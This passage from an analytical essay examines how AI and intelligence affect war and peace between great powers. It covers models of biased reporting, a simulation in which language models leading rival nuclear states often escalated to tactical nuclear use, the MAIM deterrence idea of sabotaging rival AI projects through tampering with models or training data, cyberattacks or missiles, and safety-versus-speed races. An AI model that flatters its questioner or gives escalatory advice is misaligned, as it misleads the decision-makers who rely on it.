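Now suppose the agency values victory one and a half times as much as the leader does.

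- If A has no capability, the agency tells the truth, because a hopeless war would bring it nothing.
- If A's capability is middling, the agency values war at 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.65, and the peaceful deal at 0.6. So it reports high capability, hoping the leader will demand 0.85 and the rival will refuse.
- If A's capability is high, it also reports high capability.

The leader understands this, and so infers from a report of high capability only that A is not helpless. If high and middling capability are equally likely, demanding 0.85 yields 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.625 on average, while demanding 0.6 yields 0.6. The leader therefore demands 0.85, which leads to war whenever A's capability is middling. If the agency shared the leader's preferences, it would report the truth, and Davis proves that the two sides could then always settle.

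The agency in this model already has perfect information, so giving it better AI changes nothing. AI would help only if the leader could use it to check the agency's reports, for example by questioning a system that had read the same raw intelligence. If the agency chooses what the system reads, the problem returns. The system's answers might also be skewed toward what the person asking wants to hear. Davis's result rests on one simple kind of bias, but the underlying point, that people pass on less of what they know the more their aims differ from the listener's, is well established in economics.

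Leaders might ask AI for advice as well as information. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. The models had no real country at stake, and other scenarios might have produced less escalation. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that a system that forecasts well will also give restrained advice.

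The agreement Bessent described would not prevent this, since a president who orders an attack because an AI system estimated a 90 per cent chance of success has still kept a human involved.

### Threatening sabotage instead of trusting promises

A country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to break any promise it had made, because no other country could punish it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a lead a strategic monopoly. A rival may not mind the lead itself. If the leading country could guarantee that it would leave others alone and share some of the new wealth, most governments would surely prefer that to a war between nuclear powers. But rivals have no such guarantee, and an accurate estimate of the leader's strength would only show them how little could force it to keep its promises.

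Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on threats. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain a strategic monopoly or lose control of a very powerful AI. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect such a project to succeed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already exists and resembles nuclear deterrence.

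The sabotage could start with spying, then secret tampering with a model or its training data. If that failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile attacks would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical, because data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in.

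In this arrangement, good intelligence prevents conflict even though the underlying problem is one of commitment. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat deters a programme only if the rival can see it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the same condition to AI, stating that threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can stop it. These conditions may not hold for a breakthrough in algorithms.

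The two sides may also disagree about whether sabotage would work. If A gives its project a 70 per cent chance of surviving an attack, and B gives its attack a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, A will go ahead and B will strike. This is mutual optimism again, and neither side has much experience with sabotage against a defended target of this kind.

*Superintelligence Strategy* depends heavily on cyberattacks being enough to stop a rival's AI project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) asks how vulnerable a rich, state-backed project would be to such attacks. If these projects became hard to hack, governments could only threaten them with missiles, and one might fire on a data centre and risk nuclear war. Suppose B would lose 0.5 of the prize if A succeeded, and any action B took to stop A would work. B should act when the probability of A's success, multiplied by 0.5, exceeds B's loss from acting.

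| B's way of stopping A | Expected cost to B | How likely A's success must be before B acts |
|---|---|---|
| Secret cyberattack | 0.05 | More than 10% |
| Missile strike | 0.4 | More than 80% |
| Missile strike that would probably start a wider war | 0.6 | B never acts |

If B can use low-risk cyberattacks, it can act on a slight suspicion, and will often sabotage projects that would have failed anyway. If B would need missiles to stop A, it waits until A has nearly succeeded, and if the missiles would probably start a wider war, its threat to use them isn't credible. Hardening a data centre could therefore replace frequent, minor sabotage with a rare but far more dangerous crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize part of this danger and want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres.

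### How an accurate estimate could hasten an attack

In the earlier example of preventive war, B did better to attack if it thought A had more than about a 9 per cent chance of getting a powerful new weapon. Suppose B's spies can now tell it with certainty whether A's AI project is about to succeed.

If B had thought that success was 5 per cent likely, it would have kept the peace without perfect intelligence. With it, B attacks in the one case in twenty where A is about to succeed, so the risk of war rises from zero to 5 per cent. If B had thought that success was 20 per cent likely, it would certainly have attacked without perfect intelligence. With it, B attacks only when A is about to succeed, so the risk falls from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. Perfect intelligence therefore prevents wars over projects that would have failed, but causes wars over projects that are about to succeed and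 that B would otherwise have left alone.

Showing A the same report would not by itself make a deal last. A could stop its project before B attacks if it knew what B's spies were reporting, but it would also have to prove that it had stopped. Proving this may be harder with AI than with a bomb, because private companies do much of the work and a data centre used to train a dangerous system looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use inspections to distinguish the two, so that nobody attacks ordinary services by mistake.

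Governments do not always attack when they expect a rival to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, although Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly predicted China's first test about two weeks before it took place in October 1964. But a few Chinese bombs could not have given China power over the United States. A government that expected a rival to gain a strategic monopoly through AI would have more to fear, so American restraint in 1964 is only partly reassuring.

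AI might help provide the missing guarantee. Reliable lie detection could show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty when they sign it, though not what they or their successors will want once they are stronger. An AI system that refused to help its own government dominate others would be a better safeguard, but a rival would have to confirm that the refusal was real and that the government could not retrain the system later. Even accurate estimates of relative strength do not provide either assurance.

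### Racing without fighting

Competition over AI can also end in disaster without any attack. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model technology races without war, in which each competitor chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed and an unsafe technology may cause a disaster that harms everyone. They compare races in which nobody knows any competitor's capability, races in which each competitor knows only its own, and races in which everybody knows every competitor's capability.

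Knowing more about a rival can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how close the competitors turn out to be. If they discover that they are far apart, the leader has room to be careful and the laggard gains little by neglecting safety. If they discover that they are close, both are tempted to sacrifice a little safety because doing so could decide the race. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters a lot.

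Better intelligence about who leads in AI can make war less likely and an AI accident more likely. Suppose the American government believes it is a year ahead of China, and the Chinese government believes the two are level. Better intelligence then shows both that America is three months ahead. They now agree on the gap, which removes one obstacle to a settlement. But the American government, which thought it had time for six months of safety tests, may decide it no longer does.
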